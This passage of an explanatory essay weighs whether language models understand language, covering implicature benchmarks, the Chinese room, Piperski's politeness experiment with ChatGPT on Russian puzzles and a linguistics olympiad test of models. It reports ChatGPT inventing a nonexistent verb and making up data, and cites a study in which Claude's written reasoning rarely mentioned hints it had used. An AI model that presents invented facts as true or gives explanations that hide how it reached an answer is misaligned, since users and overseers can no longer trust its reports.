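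A high score on the original schemas now shows very little, since a model may have been trained on them. New problems in a less common language are a better test, and a high score on them is decent evidence that a model can use everyday facts to interpret a pronoun. This shows understanding only in the sense of correct use, and it doesn't show that the model can use every kind of everyday fact. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of deliberately tricky questions, models averaged 40% accuracy where the answer depended on an unstated physical condition. The best model on those questions, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 73%.

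### Tests of implied meaning

Models have done worse on implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 remarks that imply something, each followed by a remark that withdraws or weakens the implication. In one, someone offers help and another person replies, "I think C was looking for someone to do X", which suggests that the first person could help C. The second person then adds, "Though they must be done by now."

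On invented dialogues like this one, people recognised the implied meaning in 91% of cases and the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode on, in 81%. On remarks from real telephone conversations, people scored 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. The gap was wider when a correct answer required recognising both the hint and its withdrawal, with people scoring 72% on the real conversations and the best model 40%.

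These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the human score came from average ratings of how likely the implied meaning was, while the models had to choose between "true" and "false". There were also only 50 real conversations. But the gaps are large, and some of the models' correct answers are not evidence of understanding. From "Some places nail them for tax", a hearer infers that not all places do. Llama 3.3 70B and another model got every item of this type right even when the researchers hid the remark. "Not all places do" is likely to be true whatever anyone has said.

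*DRInQ* (2026), which varies the context around a remark, found a similar gap. Its human annotators averaged 89%, while most of the twelve models scored around 60%. In one case, models read a speaker's confident manner as condescension, while people saw that the two speakers were siblings and read the remark as friendly. Several of the models were already old, and those that reasoned before answering generally did better, so newer models may have closed some of the gap. Even so, the club invitation seems a harder kind of problem than the suitcase, because a suitcase is always bigger than its contents, while mentioning an exam is only sometimes a way of saying no.

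### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that a program that got all of these examples right still might not understand a word. His targets included programs that answered questions about short stories. IIT Delhi's lecture slides reproduce two of these stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program asked whether he ate the hamburger has to infer the answer because it isn't in the story, just as a hearer infers that the student isn't going to the club.

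Piperski's slide calls the Chinese room a thought experiment about the limits of artificial intelligence and gives no verdict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the person following the rules is Searle himself, and his answers are so good that people outside believe there is a Chinese speaker in the room. In steps, the argument is:

1. A computer runs a program by manipulating symbols according to their shape, whatever they mean.
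2. Searle can do by hand everything that the program makes the computer do.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough to understand Chinese.

Searle argued that such symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", that is, rules for combining them but no meaning. He thought certain processes in the brain were enough to produce understanding and running a program was not, but he didn't conclude that no machine could ever understand.

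Language models fit the first two steps better than one might expect. Nobody wrote their rules by hand, but the models still work by arithmetic. Searle could in principle do that arithmetic with a pencil, though he might need millions of years for a single answer.

The systems reply is an objection to the inference from the third step to the conclusion. Searle in the room is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stacks of paper. He may not understand Chinese, but the whole system might, just as a person can understand Chinese although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

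This answer is weaker than it first appears, because it assumes that if something in Searle's head understood Chinese, he would know about it. The Russian philosopher Mikhailov (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *Мыслят ли большие языковые модели?* ("Do large language models think?"), though he is writing about machine thought in general. He follows Leibniz, who described music as the secret arithmetic of a soul that doesn't know it is counting. Much of thinking happens outside awareness, so looking inward can't settle whether thinking or understanding is going on. Mikhailov concludes that language models understand in a functional sense, although he sees deep differences between them and brains.

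According to the robot reply, the room lacks a connection between its symbols and the world, and a robot body could supply one. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers. In *Can the Chinese Robot Think?*, Sepetyi (2017) rejects a version of this reply by the Russian philosopher Vadim Vasilyev. Searle rejected the reply too, arguing that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. Searle added that anyone who makes this reply gives up the idea that running a program is sufficient for understanding, because they also require a link to the world.

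He was right about that, but the concession matters much less now that many chatbots can process images. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that such a model "would know an apple if it met one on the street", and that word vectors already supply some semantics because they place "apple" near "banana" and far from "Appalachia", which Searle's rule book did not do. Searle could reply that a picture of an apple reaches the model only as numbers. But an apple reaches a human brain only as nerve signals, so this can't by itself be what separates people from machines. The robot reply works only if the right causal link to apples is enough to make a symbol mean "apple". That is harder to settle, because something inside the system may also have to grasp the link.

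No test score can decide this, since Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect. His argument gives no reason to expect a program to fail on the suitcase or the exam, so success on them doesn't refute him.

### What people expect from a machine in conversation

Searle thought that a computer's symbols had meaning only in the minds of the people who program and use it. Piperski's 2024 article on politeness deals with those users. It starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the social image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. According to a well-known theory, politeness is a set of strategies for protecting the other person's face. Piperski observes that face matters much less with AI, because we are hardly afraid of disgracing ourselves in front of a robot vacuum cleaner or a chatbot.

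In the club invitation example, one reason to mention an exam instead of saying "no" is to spare the other person's feelings. If people don't worry about face when they talk to a chatbot, they may hint less and give it fewer implicatures to work out. Piperski doesn't draw this conclusion, but it fits his observation that users often skip greetings and goodbyes with a language model and tend to thank it only before asking for a change.

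He also reports a distinction between adaptive politeness, which means responding to the situation with empathy, and rule-based politeness, which means using set phrases on set occasions. People usually expect rule-based politeness from machines, which fits his remark that we are not yet ready to see AI as a full subject.

Like that remark, the one about face concerns people's attitudes, not what a model understands. Someone can feel no embarrassment in front of a chatbot that correctly takes the mention of an exam as a refusal, yet feel embarrassed in front of a program that understands nothing.

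## What ChatGPT's errors on Russian language puzzles show

Piperski wondered whether it still helps to be polite to a chatbot, even though people may not feel embarrassed in front of one. For his 2024 article, he gave ChatGPT 4.0 some puzzles in Russian and printed two of its replies in full, with its explanations. He used them only to illustrate the effect of politeness, and the analysis of their mistakes below is not his. Some of the mistakes are so odd that a reader could easily take them as proof that ChatGPT doesn't understand Russian words.

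### The experiment

Piperski took the puzzles from "Russian Bear", a language contest for schoolchildren. Many of its tasks are unusual, so he expected a model's answers to vary, but each task has five options and only one correct answer, which makes marking easy. He started with the ten easiest tasks for grades 6 and 7 from the 2023 contest and told ChatGPT to print only the letters of its answers. He did this four times and kept the four tasks on which the letters had varied:

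| Task | Correct answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which Ivan is not a character in Russian folk tales? | *Ivan-chai* | It is a plant, fireweed. |
| Which phrase with *iz-za* doesn't usually describe a cause? | *iz-za granitsy* | It means "from abroad", whereas *iz-za dozhdya*, for instance, means "because of rain". |
| Which noun combines with numerals? | *rybina* ("large fish") | The other four mean pork, beef, mutton and chicken meat. |
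| Which verb doesn't give another verb when *o-* replaces its prefix *ot-*? | *otsmeyat'sya* ("to finish laughing") | There is no verb *osmeyat'sya*. |

He then asked ChatGPT to solve these four tasks, using each of two prompts five times. The plain prompt was "Solve 4 tasks. Print explanations and answers." In the polite one, he began with "please", said he would be grateful for explanations and answers, and ended with "Thank you!"

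ChatGPT gave 18 correct answers out of 20 with the polite prompt and 11 out of 20 with the plain one. Its replies to the polite prompt were also longer, with a median of 2,008 characters compared with 1,615. Piperski suggests that politeness encourages longer replies, and that these are more accurate because they spell out more of the reasoning.

He acknowledges that the experiment consisted of 14 prompts to a single model, that the tasks were few and unusual, and that he didn't compare different ways of being polite.

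The 40 answers are also not independent, because ChatGPT answered the same four tasks five times per prompt. If they were, a gap as wide as 18 to 11 would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred. As it is, two tasks could account for the entire gap.

### Politeness, length and accuracy

The two printed replies don't fit Piperski's explanation very well. The reply to the polite prompt is 383 characters longer than the reply to the plain one, but about 370 of those characters come from copying out the five options under each task.

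A more promising difference is the order of the explanation and the choice. In its reply to the polite prompt, ChatGPT explains before picking an option, while in the other reply it explains afterwards. Since a language model writes from beginning to end, an explanation can help it choose only if the explanation comes first. Two replies out of ten are too few to tell whether this pattern held throughout.

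Other experiments don't show that politeness generally helps either. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Piperski cites, tested eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. On an English test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 60% with the politest prompt and 52% with the rudest. GPT-4 scored about 76% with both and did best, at 79%, with a prompt from the middle of the scale. Its English summaries of news articles got shorter as the prompts became less polite. But *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that GPT-4 produced over 14 more tokens (words or pieces of words) in response to impolite prompts.

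Rude prompts have had inconsistent effects on accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, and it scored 84.8% when they were worded very rudely and 80.8% when they were worded very politely. GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, so the length of its written reasoning can't explain the gap. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the test for a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone*, the scores were 82.6% for very rude wording and 82.2% for very polite wording. On 570 other questions, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 82.4% to 71.2% but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

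Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing Piperski's explanation, because they asked the models to write out their reasoning. GPT-4o's replies were shortest and most accurate after a rude prompt. This seems to count against Piperski's explanation, but accuracy varied by only 1.2 percentage points between tones. The rude prompt also told the model not to give "any extra text", so that instruction, rather than the tone, may have shortened the replies.

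Some of their individual cases do support him. After the rude prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 25 questions wrong that it had answered correctly after a neutral one. In about 20 of these it chose a plausible wrong option, often by taking a shortcut, whereas after the neutral prompt it tended to recheck the options.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) offers the best clue to what may have happened in Piperski's experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each, in prompts that began with either "Please" or "I order you". Accuracy on one question differed by 61 percentage points between the two versions, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Across the whole set, the difference was negligible. An experiment with four tasks could easily include one or two questions like these.

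Politeness may affect other qualities of a reply more than its correctness. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, rated replies on qualities such as clarity and depth, and found that polite prompts improved them by up to 11%. The best tone varied among the languages they tested, which did not include Russian. Deferential prompts worked best in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

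### A fish and two verbs

After the polite prompt, ChatGPT correctly chose *rybina* as the noun that combines with numerals. A Russian can say *dve rybiny*, "two big fish", but can't normally count pork or beef this way. But ChatGPT explained its choice by saying that *rybina* is a rare word that people don't use with numerals the way they use the other nouns. This is false, and if it were true, it would be a reason to reject *rybina*.

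ChatGPT may simply have picked the odd one out. All five nouns end in *-ina*, but in four of them the ending marks a kind of meat, and in *rybina* it marks a single large fish. Someone who noticed only that four of the words name meat would get the right answer without thinking about numerals. The explanation is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

After the plain prompt, ChatGPT chose *kuryatina*, chicken meat, because one can say "two kilograms of chicken". But the numeral in that phrase counts the kilograms, and one can just as well say "two kilograms of pork".

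With the plain prompt on the verb task, ChatGPT chose *otkazat'sya*, "to refuse", because it claimed that changing the prefix gives no new verb. But changing it gives *okazat'sya*, "to turn out", which is very common. ChatGPT also listed the non-existent *osmeyat'sya* among the real verbs. With the polite prompt, it went through the five verbs one by one, wrote that *okazat'sya* exists and *osmeyat'sya* doesn't, and chose the correct option. So the first mistake can't be due to the model never having learned *okazat'sya*.

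ChatGPT made three kinds of error. It chose *otkazat'sya*, which any marking scheme would count as wrong. It chose *rybina* for a false reason but still earned full marks, because Piperski counted only the options chosen. It also treated *osmeyat'sya* as a real verb, which is a fabrication, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The second and third kinds may not affect a test score at all, so 18 out of 20 doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave 18 sound explanations.

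### Why a model invents things

*Osmeyat'sya* doesn't exist, but it is a natural word to invent. The prefix *o-* is common, *smeyat'sya* means "to laugh", and *osmeyat'*, without the reflexive ending, is a real verb meaning "to ridicule". A program trained to produce likely text has learned that Russian verbs are built like this. Children make similar errors when they say "goed" instead of "went".

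This doesn't explain why a model's made-up answers sound so confident. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing both reward guessing. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes gives that answer. Piperski's tasks were of this type, since each had five options and none was "not sure".

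ChatGPT also fabricated material in tasks other than puzzles. In *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies*, the paper behind Brookes's experiment with newspaper lines, Curry, Baker and Brookes also had ChatGPT 4 look for direct and indirect questions in texts. It failed to identify them properly and at times made up data. It did better at sorting isolated words by topic, but tended to go by their surface meaning. In an online support group for people with diabulimia, an eating disorder linked to diabetes, members often used "problem" as a euphemism for the condition. ChatGPT put the word under emotions, but it had received only a list of words, while the human analysts had read the posts.

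### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The *rybina* explanation reveals a confused train of thought only if ChatGPT actually reached its answer that way. A model's explanation is more text that it has produced, and it may not describe how the model got its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

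This makes explanations weaker evidence. The reason ChatGPT gives, whether good or false, doesn't show whether it reached its answer by a sensible route or a confused one. Sceptics who dismiss its correct explanations as mere word patterns can't treat its incorrect ones as evidence of how it thinks.

People give false reasons too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. They understood what stockings were, although they were wrong about their own reasons.

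### From mistakes to a lack of understanding

These mistakes don't prove that ChatGPT doesn't understand Russian, because people who understand the words can make them too. People often get school puzzles wrong, and the experiments on soup and other everyday topics showed that they can also solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another.

A sceptic could reply that the mistakes matter because they are so strange. A tired Russian might overlook *okazat'sya*, but would be unlikely to choose a noun because it goes with numerals and then explain that it doesn't. This is a better argument, and it suggests that ChatGPT 4.0 didn't connect its answer, its explanation and the question the way a person would. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT had no grasp of the words, especially since it analysed all five verbs correctly in the same reply.

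Some strange mistakes may also occur because models receive text as tokens rather than letters. Replacing *ot-* with *o-* means deleting one letter, which might be hard for a program that never receives the letters separately. But this can't fully explain the verb mistake, since ChatGPT made all five changes correctly after the polite prompt. It also doesn't explain the mistake with *rybina*, because that task doesn't require changing any letters.

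The replies show that ChatGPT 4.0 was unreliable. If understanding a word means using it correctly, it seems reasonable to say that the model understood these words some of the time, or well enough for some purposes. This fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no.

Newer models are much better but still not perfectly consistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people in *Humanity's First Exam*. They chose their starting questions somewhat as Piperski chose his tasks, keeping only those that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a family of similar questions correctly on repeated tries. Most wrong answers involved interpreting pictures, though, and extra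 reasoning helped much more with text.

### Harder puzzles in 2026

Piperski's result applies to ChatGPT 4.0, which is now several generations old. No published rerun of his four tasks on a current model has turned up. A high score from a newer model would be hard to interpret, because the model may have been trained on his article, which includes the tasks and their answers.

Much harder puzzles give a better idea of what newer models can do, and Piperski helped to organise a test that used them. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, used the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. Each problem gives contestants a small amount of data from a language they have probably never seen, such as Komnzo or Iquito. They have to work out the rules, apply them to new words or sentences, and explain them. Piperski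 and a colleague uploaded the problems to a private dataset, so no model could have seen them before.

Members of the olympiad jury marked the replies by the same criteria they use for people, which include points for the explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5. The lowest score to win a gold medal was 70, and only three of the 255 contestants did better than Claude. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored at silver-medal level. Earlier studies had consistently found that even the best models did badly on such puzzles.

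Prior knowledge of the languages doesn't seem to explain these scores. When Sánchez and colleagues removed the names of the languages and the background information about them, scores fell slightly on average, but the drop was not statistically significant. So the models must have worked out much of the grammar and vocabulary from the examples, somewhat as a reader works out *kashne* from five quotations. The examples came with English translations, so this is good evidence that the models can relate one set of forms to another, but it doesn't show much about whether they connect words to things in the world.

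The jury also found inconsistencies like those in the replies Piperski printed. In a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, Gemini's initial explanation was that the names of objects were formed by doubling colour words. When asked directly in a later question how the colour words were formed, it gave the correct explanation, that some of them are formed by doubling. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation for each question, which probably encouraged such inconsistencies. But they also found that human contestants tend to build one compact analysis of all the data, while the models more often worked from question to question.

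The weaker models produced most of the fabrications. One model gave a term for "completely black" that wasn't in the data, apparently by analogy with the listed terms for "black" and "completely white". This is the same kind of plausible invention as *osmeyat'sya*.

The models still tended to struggle with the same parts of the problems as the contestants, with a correlation of 0.57. This would be surprising if the models' methods were completely unrelated to people's, although a pattern with few examples is hard to find by any method.

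Sánchez and colleagues also ran an open competition for small models, in which spelling out more reasoning did not always help. Teams that tried asking a model to reason step by step scored about 1.6 points lower on average with this method than without it, though the models had only 30 minutes for all the problems. The winning team scored 19.8 on automatic marking, while the organisers had got only 9.4 from the same model. The team did not retrain the model and mostly changed how the program chose and formatted its output. For example, it switched off a setting that penalises repeated characters, because words in these languages often contain them.
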